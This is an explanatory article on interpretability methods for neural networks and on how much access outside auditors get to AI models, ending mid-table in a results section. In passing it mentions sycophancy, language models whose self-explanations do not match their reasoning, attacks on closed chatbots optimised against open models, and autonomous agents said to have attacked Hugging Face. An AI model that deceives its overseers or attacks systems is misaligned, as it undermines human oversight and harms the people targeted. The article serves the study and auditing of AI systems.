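# Explaining the inside of a neural network: neuron statistics compared with feature visualisation, semantic dictionaries and attribution

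## Neurons, activations and four ways of explaining them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose how to arrange the layers and how to train the network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers over many examples until most of the outputs are correct. Because people don't set these numbers by hand, they don't know in advance what any of them is for. Interpretability is research into what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does.

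Outputs reveal a good deal about a network, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models with identical outputs may carry out very different computations. One may rely on features that hold up on new data and the other on shortcuts that break. Someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell the two apart until the second one fails. The survey traces modern attempts to look inside networks back to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 developed ways to picture what the image classifier AlexNet had learned. They found edges in its early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. Much of the later work concerns language models, but the ideas are still easiest to learn from image networks, because a reader can check a claim about a dog's ear by looking at the picture.

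### Inside a small image classifier

In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Statistical Analysis for Mechanistic Explainability of Artificial Neural Networks*, Szeliga (2025) trained a network small enough to describe in full. It sorts 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes, including airplanes, cats, dogs and ships. Each photograph enters the network as 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

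A *neuron* is one computing unit of the network. It takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + \dots + w_d q_d + b)$$

Here the $q$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is the constant (the bias) and $a$ is the neuron's *activation*. Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay fixed. The activation changes with every photograph.

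A *layer* is a set of neurons at the same stage of the computation. Szeliga's network has ten convolutional layers, then a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, then an output of ten scores, one per class. Szeliga recorded activations in all eleven layers before the output. A convolutional layer runs each of its detectors across the image, one small patch at a time, with the same weights at every position. A *channel* is one such detector together with its outputs across the image.

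The activations of a convolutional layer therefore form a block of numbers. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describe it as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel. Szeliga's third convolutional layer has 64 channels. If the convolutions keep the width and height of what they receive, as is common, the image has shrunk to 16 by 16 positions by that stage, and one photograph produces 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 activations in that layer alone. A corner of a single channel might look like this (the numbers are invented):

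| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Centre | 0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

This detector responded to something towards the right. Szeliga averages each channel over all positions to get one number, which is 1.0 for these nine cells. A channel with an activation of 1.0 in every cell would have the same average, so the average shows how strongly the detector responded but not where. Averaging also reduces the data to a manageable 1,536 numbers per photograph, one for each of the 1,024 channels in the ten convolutional layers and one for each of the 512 fully connected neurons.

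Writers use the word "neuron" differently. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) use it only for a single cell of the block, which is one channel at one position. Szeliga uses it for the whole channel. The wider sense is convenient for asking what a detector responds to, and the narrower sense matters only when position is relevant.

Several of the methods use *gradients*. A gradient is the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. If raising a neuron's activation from 2.0 to 2.1 raises the score for "dog" by 0.03, the gradient of the score with respect to that neuron is 0.3. Software can compute gradients for every neuron, or for every pixel, by working backwards through the layers from the chosen output. A gradient is reliable only for small changes around the current input, because a neuron at zero may stay at zero as the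 input begins to change and then start to respond.

### Four questions about one network

Suppose the network labels a photograph "dog" and a neuron in a late layer has a high activation for that photograph. A researcher could ask four different questions.

*Population-level analysis* describes how a neuron behaves in general, rather than how it responds to any one photograph. The researcher runs many photographs through the network, collects the neuron's activations and describes the pattern, such as a higher average for dogs and horses than for everything else. This pattern is a correlation. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who borrow their framework from neuroscience, warn that a component may respond selectively during a task without playing any causal part in it. Finding out whether damage to the component harms performance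 on the task takes a separate experiment.

*Attribution* explains one output for one photograph by dividing the credit for it among the pixels or the neurons. A familiar form is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the photograph that marks the pixels with the most influence on the label. A map that highlights the ears in one photograph does not show whether ears matter in the next. As Barez and colleagues note, it also does not show how the network represents and uses those pixels across its layers.

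*Feature visualisation* produces a picture of what excites a neuron most, by adjusting an image step by step until the neuron responds strongly. Like a population statistic, the picture describes the neuron rather than a particular photograph. But a statistic can include weak and middling responses as well as strong ones, whereas optimisation generally yields just one extreme example, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concede.

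A *semantic dictionary* shows what the layer detected in this image. It pairs each neuron's activation on the image with a picture of what that neuron detects, then sorts the pairs by activation strength. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues introduced the term and worked with GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier. Their entries include pictures that people would readily describe as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. The dictionary does not show which detections led to the label, so they use attribution for that.

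Feature visualisation, like population statistics, gives a general explanation rather than a case-by-case one. A semantic dictionary is partly general and partly case-by-case, since it describes one photograph using pictures that are supposed to hold for all photographs.

### When one neuron answers to several things

That assumption can fail, because some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

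This problem affects every method that treats the single neuron as its unit. For the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, a population statistic would show a raised average for cats and for automobiles, but not whether the neuron detects something they share or a separate feature of each. Attribution might give the neuron much of the credit for the label "cat", which would mislead a reader who knew it as a car detector. A single optimised picture might show only the cat, and a semantic dictionary would then put that picture beside an activation that a car had caused. Explanations in words have the same weakness. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), a paper on language models, most methods still assign each neuron one fixed description, which hides the mixture and makes the neuron's activations harder to predict.

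Estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic depend heavily on how they are counted. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding by Mu and Andreas that 31% of neurons are polysemantic at their highest activations, and reports a figure of about 85% over the full range of activations. The second count is strict, since it includes any neuron that responds to unrelated things, even weakly. It may also be too high, because the same paper finds that the labels for some ranges of activation are little more than lists of colours, which suggests no definite concept at all. Even so, a method that analyses only the strongest responses will miss much of whatever mixture exists.

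*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, and that in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises towards the later layers. Those are also the layers whose neurons we would most like to match with whole objects.

All these counts depend on a judgement about which things are related. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, which respond to different things with a shared meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is faceted, while one that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic. The paper describes this distinction as subjective, since nobody has formally defined "shared meaning".

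There is a decent case for continuing to study single neurons. The cut-off at zero acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are distinct units in the computation itself, not just a convenient way to divide up the numbers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also compared neurons with random combinations of neurons and found that the combinations often seemed interpretable, but less often than the neurons did. However, Barez and colleagues describe a field that has increasingly moved to other units, usually combinations of neurons found by an algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder. A popular rationale for the move is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there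 were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### The claim of the Tartu thesis

Szeliga's thesis compares these approaches directly. Szeliga argues that methods that explain single decisions give detailed information about each case, but their explanations do not extend easily to general rules, and each one takes too much work for anyone to collect a representative sample. Population-level analysis describes the network's behaviour across many inputs from the start, which Szeliga considers its advantage over those methods. However, it requires access to the inside of the network, and its results have "low legibility" and take expertise to use.

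Szeliga also places the thesis's approach between feature visualisation and semantic dictionaries. Feature visualisation can produce synthetic images that excite a neuron but carry no useful information, while Szeliga considers semantic dictionaries limited by what natural language can express. The criticism of semantic dictionaries is odd, because Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built theirs from pictures to avoid the detail lost when a neuron's meaning is put into words.

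The thesis provides modest evidence. It is a 30-credit master's thesis, signed on 31 December 2025, and universities examine such work without the peer review of a journal or conference. It covers one small network and one dataset. Szeliga ran no attribution method, drew no feature visualisations and built no semantic dictionary, so the comparison with them is argued from the literature rather than tested by experiment. Szeliga also did not switch off or alter any neuron to see the effect. The study therefore does not meet the definition of "mechanistic", a word in its title, that Barez and colleagues use, which requires interventions that can support causal claims. To Szeliga's credit, the thesis includes figures for each layer, and Szeliga says plainly that one of the statistical methods did not work as expected.

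Both halves of the claim need testing against stronger work. Population statistics generalise only if a pattern found in one sample of photographs reappears in new ones and is related to what the neuron contributes to the output. The claim also assumes that explanations of single cases cannot be produced in bulk and combined, but the survey by Barez and colleagues lists scalability among the strengths of input attribution. Needing internal access is a relative disadvantage of population statistics only if the rival methods can do without it, and any method that uses gradients needs a way to obtain them. Legibility depends on the reader. A table of 1,536 averages may suit an engineer comparing two versions of a network but be useless to someone who wants to know why it classified a photo of their dog as a horse.

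## Finding out what access each method needs

Szeliga trained the Tartu classifier and could therefore read every number in it. Most people who want a network explained have less access. An outside safety researcher, for example, may be able to send a company's model thousands of questions but not see its activations. The access an owner permits often determines the choice of method before anyone considers which method would explain the most.

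### Six levels of access

With *outputs only*, the researcher supplies inputs and sees what the network returns, which may be all ten class scores or just the winning label. From the scores, the researcher can see that covering a dog's ears made "dog" less likely, but the label doesn't change until another class overtakes "dog".

The next two levels add the neurons' *activations* and then *gradients*. Access to the *weights* means having the trained network as a file the researcher can run on their own computer. With the *ability to change activations*, the researcher can set a neuron to zero during the computation and compare the output with the normal one. The last level adds the *training data*.

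These levels of access are not strictly ordered. Someone who has the weights and knows how the layers fit together can record activations, compute gradients and alter neurons. But a company can offer activations or even interventions through an interface without releasing the weights. Access to the training data is separate, because a trained network contains no list of the photographs it was trained on.

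People who write about audits use coarser terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls output-only access *black-box*, limited access to the inside *grey-box*, and full access, including weights and gradients, *white-box*. *Outside-the-box* access covers training data, source code, documentation and other information about how developers built and used the system. The paper also defines *de facto white-box* access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights.

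The table gives the least access with which each method can run.

| Method | Least access | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Outputs | The input to explain, and preferably scores rather than a bare label |
| Neuron statistics | Activations | Many inputs, sorted into classes |
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | A picture for every neuron, which usually takes gradients to make |
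| Learned dictionary | Activations | A very large number of inputs |
| Gradient-based attribution | Gradients | The input to explain |
| Feature visualisation | Gradients back to the input | Constraints that keep the picture recognisable |
| Ablation | Ability to change activations | Outputs with and without the change |
| Tracing a fault to the examples behind it | Training data | Some idea of what to look for |

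Occlusion, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and the general form of SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) all alter the input and measure how the output changes, so they don't need access to the network's internals. The access needed for semantic dictionaries is more debatable. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues illustrated each neuron with optimised pictures, which require gradients. A researcher without gradients could instead use the photographs that activate each neuron most, which can be found from activations alone.

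### What this means for neuron statistics

Szeliga slightly overstates the access needed when listing "the requirement for access to the internal network parameters" among the main disadvantages of the thesis's methods. The statistical procedure doesn't use the parameters, which are the weights and biases. It uses the activations on 500 test photographs (500 × 1,536 = 768,000 after averaging), the true class of each photograph and the class that the network assigned. A company could produce a file of these data in-house and share it without releasing the weights.

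Neuron statistics require access to a model's activations, which is a drawback compared with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, since anyone who can query the model can run those. It is not a drawback compared with feature visualisation, which needs gradients all the way back to the pixels. A semantic dictionary needs the same activations as a neuron statistic, and pictures as well. In the auditors' terms, grey-box access could be enough for neuron statistics, while feature visualisation normally needs white-box or de facto white-box access.

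Without access to gradients, a researcher can estimate them, though inefficiently, by changing one input value at a time and recording how the neuron's activation changes. For Szeliga's network, estimating one gradient takes 3,073 runs (one for the original photograph and one for each of its 3,072 values), and feature visualisation needs a new gradient at each of many steps. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient estimates of gradients that white-box access would supply directly.

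The recipient of a file of activations has to trust whoever made it, because the developer could have chosen unrepresentative photographs or recorded a different version of the network. The recipient also cannot use the file to intervene on the network, and so can establish only correlations from it.

### The argument that outputs are not enough

Output-only methods may be enough for many purposes, but Casper and colleagues argue that they are not enough for a rigorous audit, meaning a structured evaluation that can uncover a system's risks. Their main reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Auditors can prove that a failure exists by finding one query that produces a harmful answer, but they can't rule the failure out by collecting harmless answers. They have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without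 fixing the underlying flaw.

Outputs also do not show which part of a system did what. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request. Casper and colleagues also distrust explanations made from outputs alone. These often misidentify which features of an input caused the decision, and adversaries can manipulate them to make a harmful decision look innocent. Asking a language model to explain itself does not solve this, because its justification tends not to match its actual reasoning.

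Casper and colleagues illustrate the alternative with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently depending on whether a user claims to be conservative or liberal. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for differences. With activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. They reason that if the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence than outputs alone could give that the model will not pander in this way.

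The example is less convincing than the general argument. A classifier may fail only because it is too simple to read the information in the form in which the model stored it. A model that has just processed the user's statement will probably retain some trace of it, and finding that trace would not show that the model uses it. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis of a network's mechanisms. Several of them also worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and has an interest in wider access, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

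*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least have access to a model's outputs. Querying a model is easy, works the same way whatever is inside it, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This claim has some merit, because outputs are themselves behaviour, whereas activations have to be interpreted correctly before they tell us anything about behaviour.

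"Guaranteed" is too strong, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists obstacles that evaluators meet in practice, including providers that substitute a compressed or weaker model without notice under heavy load, and updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results. An unannounced substitution would also distort neuron statistics, because the averages would mix activations from two networks. The disagreement is also narrower than the titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more than outputs, and Casper and colleagues never propose auditing without outputs.

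### Security, trade secrets and the replies

Developers have two main reasons for refusing deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The worry has a technical basis. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers inferred details of a model's architecture from only the probabilities it returned. Activations can reveal more. For example, anyone who opened Szeliga's file would see that the fully connected layer has 512 neurons. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations could allow an outsider to reconstruct parameters. Evaluators who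 work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time.

Most of the replies involve letting auditors analyse a model without taking it away. With mediated access, the auditor submits an analysis through an interface, the developer's servers run it, and only the results come back. Auditors can also work on site. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can add confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

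None of this fully removes the problem. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure is an open area of research. They propose a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, but are unsure whether a company could give visiting auditors the same incentives to protect its secrets as its own staff have. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, still require all parties to be online at the same time. They nevertheless think the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires. That is weak support, because those assessments involved limited access, and companies may not find deeper ones worth the risk.

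### Who gets inside in practice

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run nearly every method in the table. The exceptions are methods that need the training data, which the developer may still withhold. For closed models, the methods outsiders can use depend on what access the developer grants or the law requires.

In 2024 Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Charnock and colleagues described only modest progress by January 2026. Some evaluators could read a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, but they often had days rather than weeks. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that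 outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some stage of training, and receiving one can mean only permission to query it, without access to its weights.

The companies promised more access in September 2026, after autonomous agents run by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment by evaluators embedded in the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, their access would be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised "employee-like access".

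Anthropic began to do this in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

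Because the architecture is excluded, an evaluator would not know what layers a model has and could hardly choose which neurons to record or switch off. An interface could offer activations under neutral labels, but the number of activations would still reveal something about the layout. Generous access to internal documents may therefore be of little use for the methods in the table.

OpenAI announced its own pilot in November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to provide checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols, similar to the arrangement Casper and colleagues recommended. Goodfire's work is the closest to neuron-level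 analysis, because it will apply its interpretability tools to models during training. Goodfire will publish what it finds, but ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it partly a contractor helping to improve the models it assesses.

Critics consider the pilot much narrower than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical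 infeasibility, security or intellectual property. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses that it can publicly explain the limits of its work. Casper and colleagues asked for this, because readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

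Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, summarised on the European Commission's page *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, or appoint independent experts to do so, without depending on a company's goodwill. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This power would not cover a ten-class image classifier like Szeliga's.

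Article 92 mentions interfaces and source code but doesn't define "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more specific. It allows the Commission to request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". That wording appears to cover both recording activations and ablation. The Commission may request any level of access that the provider's employees have, provided that it suits the purpose of the evaluation. It may also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

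Finding the experts could be difficult because the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. People who gained experience as embedded evaluators at these companies may therefore face questions about their independence.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is less specific. Signatories are asked to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make this concrete: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. Grey-box access could allow neuron statistics if it includes activations. Feature visualisation would need white-box access, which they suggest for models with step-changes in capability, or where privacy-preserving tools make it practical.

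### Working on a substitute

When a model is closed, a researcher can study a substitute, such as an open-weight model of similar design or a network trained to imitate the closed model's outputs. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude-2 by optimising them against an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. This approach is sound for attacks because anyone who can query the closed model can test whether they work. Checking a description of one of the closed model's neurons, however, requires access to that neuron.

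Matching outputs do not imply matching activations, and a little algebra shows why. Let $z$ be a neuron's sum before the cut-off at zero, and $v$ the outgoing weight through which it passes on its activation. Multiply its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number $c$, and divide the outgoing weight by $c$. Its contribution to the next layer stays the same:

$$\frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\;cz) = v\,\max(0,\;z)$$

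With $c = 2$, an activation of 1.0 becomes 2.0 and an outgoing weight of 0.6 becomes 0.3, so the contribution is still 0.6. The two networks therefore can't be distinguished by their outputs. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged, so neuron 17 in one network need not correspond to neuron 17 in another.

Neither change would affect Szeliga's method much. It measures each neuron against its own standard deviation, which doubles when the activations double, and reordering the neurons only changes their names. A more serious problem is that networks with the same outputs can compute them in different ways, as Barez and colleagues warn. One network might have a neuron for dogs' ears, while another spreads the same information over several neurons. Training a substitute to copy the outputs more closely does not rule this out.

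An earlier version of the same model is a better substitute, but it can still be misleading. In the last convolutional layer of Szeliga's network, the average neuron distinguished 7.9 of the ten classes from the rest after one pass through the training data, 8.8 after 25 passes and 9.1 after 50, so only a late checkpoint would have given nearly the right average. Even when the averages are close, individual neurons may have changed roles.

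Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that avoids the transfer problem. The developer gives auditors full access to a mock version of the model and its data, the auditors write and test their analysis on it, and the developer then runs the finished analysis on the real model. But this requires the developer's cooperation, which people who use a substitute model usually don't have.

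## Measuring how neurons respond across many inputs

In a population-level analysis, a researcher chooses the inputs and sorts them into classes, records the activations, reduces each channel to one number, compares the classes and displays the result. The choices made at each step affect the findings. Szeliga's choices were simple, so their effects are fairly easy to follow.

### Choosing the inputs and the classes

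Szeliga sampled 500 photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set, about 50 per class, and recorded the network's activations on them after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The photographs stayed the same, so any change in activations between epochs came from training.

The sample limits what researchers can discover. A neuron that detects snow appears inactive if none of the photographs contains snow. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, had a mild version of this problem when they searched a CIFAR-10 classifier for groups of images that produce similar activations in a layer. They found a group of night scenes among the training images but not among the test images. Larger samples generally produced more and finer groups.

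The choice of classes matters as much as the choice of photographs. Szeliga used the ten CIFAR-10 labels, but notes that the method works with any grouping that puts each input in exactly one class, such as day and night. Photographs can be grouped by their true label, to relate a neuron to what is in the picture, or by the network's prediction, to relate it to the decision. The two groupings differ only for photographs that the network misclassifies.

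Labels can also hide a pattern. A neuron that responds to blue backgrounds might have a high average for both airplanes and ships, but the averages alone would not show that the cause was the sky and the sea. Bäuerle and colleagues instead use a clustering algorithm, which needs no labels, to group inputs by their activations across a whole layer. In ResNet50 V2, a larger image classifier, one group consisted of people holding fish. The researchers then checked the training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, and found that almost all of them show someone holding the fish. The network may therefore have learned the context along with the fish, which averages by label would not show. One drawback of this method is that a person has to look at each group and decide what its members have in common.

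### Reducing each channel to one number

Bäuerle and colleagues compare averaging, which Szeliga uses, with three alternatives. The table shows the result of each method for the nine-cell channel from the earlier example, which responded towards the right of the image, and for a channel with an activation of 1.0 in every cell.

| Summary | Response towards the right | Even response | What it captures |
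|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3.0 | 1.0 | Strongest response anywhere |
| Minimum and maximum | 0 and 3.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | Range of responses |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | Total amount of response |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1.0 and 1.1 | 1.0 and 0 | Amount, and how unevenly it is spread |

Bäuerle and colleagues tried these on an early layer of the classifier Inception V3, using a set of images in which some had artificial white backgrounds. The maximum grouped the white-background images with photographs that merely contained bright areas. The mean separated the two kinds but split the white-background images into three groups. The mean and standard deviation together put most of the white-background images in a single group.

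The mean is a reasonable choice, but it gives low values to channels that detect small things. If a channel has 256 positions and responds at only one of them, with an activation of 3.0, its mean is about 0.01. A faint response of 0.02 at every position would give a higher mean. If each pooling step in Szeliga's network halves the width and height, the mean covers 1,024 positions in the first layer but only four in the tenth. Averaging could therefore explain some of the difference between early and late layers.

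### Testing for active classes

Szeliga's first analysis finds each neuron's *active classes*, the classes on which its mean activation differs significantly from its mean on all other inputs. For each neuron and class, Szeliga runs Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two groups have the same mean that does not assume they have the same variance. The set of active classes is

$$C_A = \{\,c : p_c < \alpha\,\}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

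Here $p_c$ is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true means were equal. (The thesis writes the condition as the probability that the activations differ being below α, which is the wrong way round if taken literally.)

Suppose a neuron has these invented activations:

- five dogs: 1.6, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8
- ten other photographs: 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.2

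The means are 2.2 and 1.2, and the sample variances are 0.20 and 0.50. Welch's statistic divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}} = \frac{2.2 - 1.2}{\sqrt{0.20/5 + 0.50/10}} = \frac{1.0}{0.3} \approx 3.33$$

How large $t$ has to be depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well the samples pin down the variances:

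$$\nu = \frac{(0.04 + 0.05)^2}{0.04^2/4 + 0.05^2/9} \approx 12$$

With 12 degrees of freedom, $t$ falls outside the range from −2.18 to 2.18 only 5% of the time if the true means are equal. The value of 3.33 is well outside that range, so "dog" is an active class for this neuron.

The result depends on the sample size as well as the difference between the means. If the dogs' mean were 1.7, $t$ would be 1.67 and "dog" would not be active. With ten times as many photographs and the same means and variances, $t$ would be about 5.3 and "dog" would be active, although the neuron had not changed. Counts of active classes are therefore comparable only if they come from samples of similar size.

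The test also works in both directions, so a class can be active because the neuron responds to it less than to the others. This makes the number of active classes harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 6 for dogs and 1 for each of the other nine classes, with a standard deviation of 1 within every class and 50 photographs per class. When we test cats, the comparison group includes the dogs, which raise its mean to about 1.56. The test gives a $t$ of about −3.3, so "cat" is active. The same is true of the other eight non-dog classes, so a neuron that singles out dogs can have ten active classes.

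Szeliga calls neurons with ten active classes "hyperactive" and recognises that they need a closer look. They might have a different level for each class, or a few levels shared between classes, none of which can be considered "passive". The dog neuron is a third case, because it has an obvious passive level but the test still counts every class as active.

### Activation bands and five types of neuron

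The second analysis looks at where each class's activations lie. Szeliga treats a neuron's output as a combination of normal distributions, one per class. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of photographs in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on that class. The overall distribution of activations is then

$$p(a) = \sum_{c} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_c, \sigma_c^2)$$

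Each class forms a band of activations, which Szeliga draws as a box plot. Most neurons fit one of five types:

| Type | Activations |
|---|---|
| Dead | Zero for every input |
| Inactive | One shared band, not at zero, for all inputs |
| Binary | Two levels, often with most inputs at zero |
| Multi-stable | More than two bands whose middle halves do not overlap |
| Continuous | Overlapping bands that are still distinct |

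The dog neuron would be binary, because nine classes share one level and dogs have another. The bands can therefore distinguish neurons with the same number of active classes. Szeliga found mainly continuous neurons in the early layers and all five types in the later ones, but gives no counts.

The assumption that activations are normally distributed is less well supported than the thesis suggests. Szeliga checked it with the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose statistic $W$ is close to 1 for a sample from a normal distribution. The average $W$ after 50 epochs was 0.83, which Szeliga takes as support for the assumption. But for a class of 50 photographs, the test rejects normality at the 5% level when $W$ is below about 0.95. The average in layer 10 was only 0.66. The average skewness of activations also rose during training, from 1.05 to 1.41.

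The average $W$ of 0.83 counts every neuron equally, so the last layer, with 512 of the 1,536 neurons, gets a third of the weight. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) handles a similar imbalance by averaging within each layer first and then across layers. Doing the same here raises the average $W$ to 0.89, which is still too low.

Welch's test can tolerate some non-normality in the activations, because it relies on the mean of each group being roughly normal, and means are closer to normal than single activations. Non-normality affects the bands more. If a neuron is inactive for most dogs and very active for a few, a mean and a standard deviation describe its response to dogs badly. The box plots at least show this skew.

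### Two scores from pairs of photographs

The third analysis compares photographs in pairs. Let $n(x)$ be the neuron's activation on photograph $x$, $g(x)$ the true class and $f(x)$ the class that the network assigns. The threshold $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations over all the photographs. The *class sensitivity score* is the share of pairs from different classes on which the activation differs by more than the threshold:

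$$p_1 = P\big(|n(x)-n(y)| > \varepsilon \;\big|\; g(x)\neq g(y)\big)$$

The *output-change score* starts from the pairs on which the activation differs by more than the threshold, and gives the share that the network classifies differently:

$$p_2 = P\big(f(x)\neq f(y) \;\big|\; |n(x)-n(y)| > \varepsilon\big)$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 and 2.6 for two images of dogs, 0.4 for a cat and 0.2 for a ship. The standard deviation is about 1.3. Five of the six pairs combine different classes, and the activations differ by more than one standard deviation in four of those five, all except the cat and the ship. The class sensitivity score is therefore 4/5 = 0.8. Now suppose the network mistakes the second dog for a cat and gets the rest right. It assigns the two images to different classes in three of the four pairs with a large difference in activation, so the output-change score is 3/4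 = 0.75.

The quantity $p_2$, which Szeliga calls "correlation", has no sign and does not measure how closely two quantities rise and fall together. *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam and colleagues, 2017) used an actual correlation coefficient, correlating each neuron's activation with the network's output across 50 slightly noisy copies of one photograph. This ranks neurons by the strength of the relationship and needs no threshold, but the results describe only inputs close to that photograph rather than a population of inputs.

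### What the experiment found

The table gives the averages for each layer after 50 epochs. Layer 11 is the fully connected layer, with its dead neurons left out.

| Layer | Active classes | Class sensitivity | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
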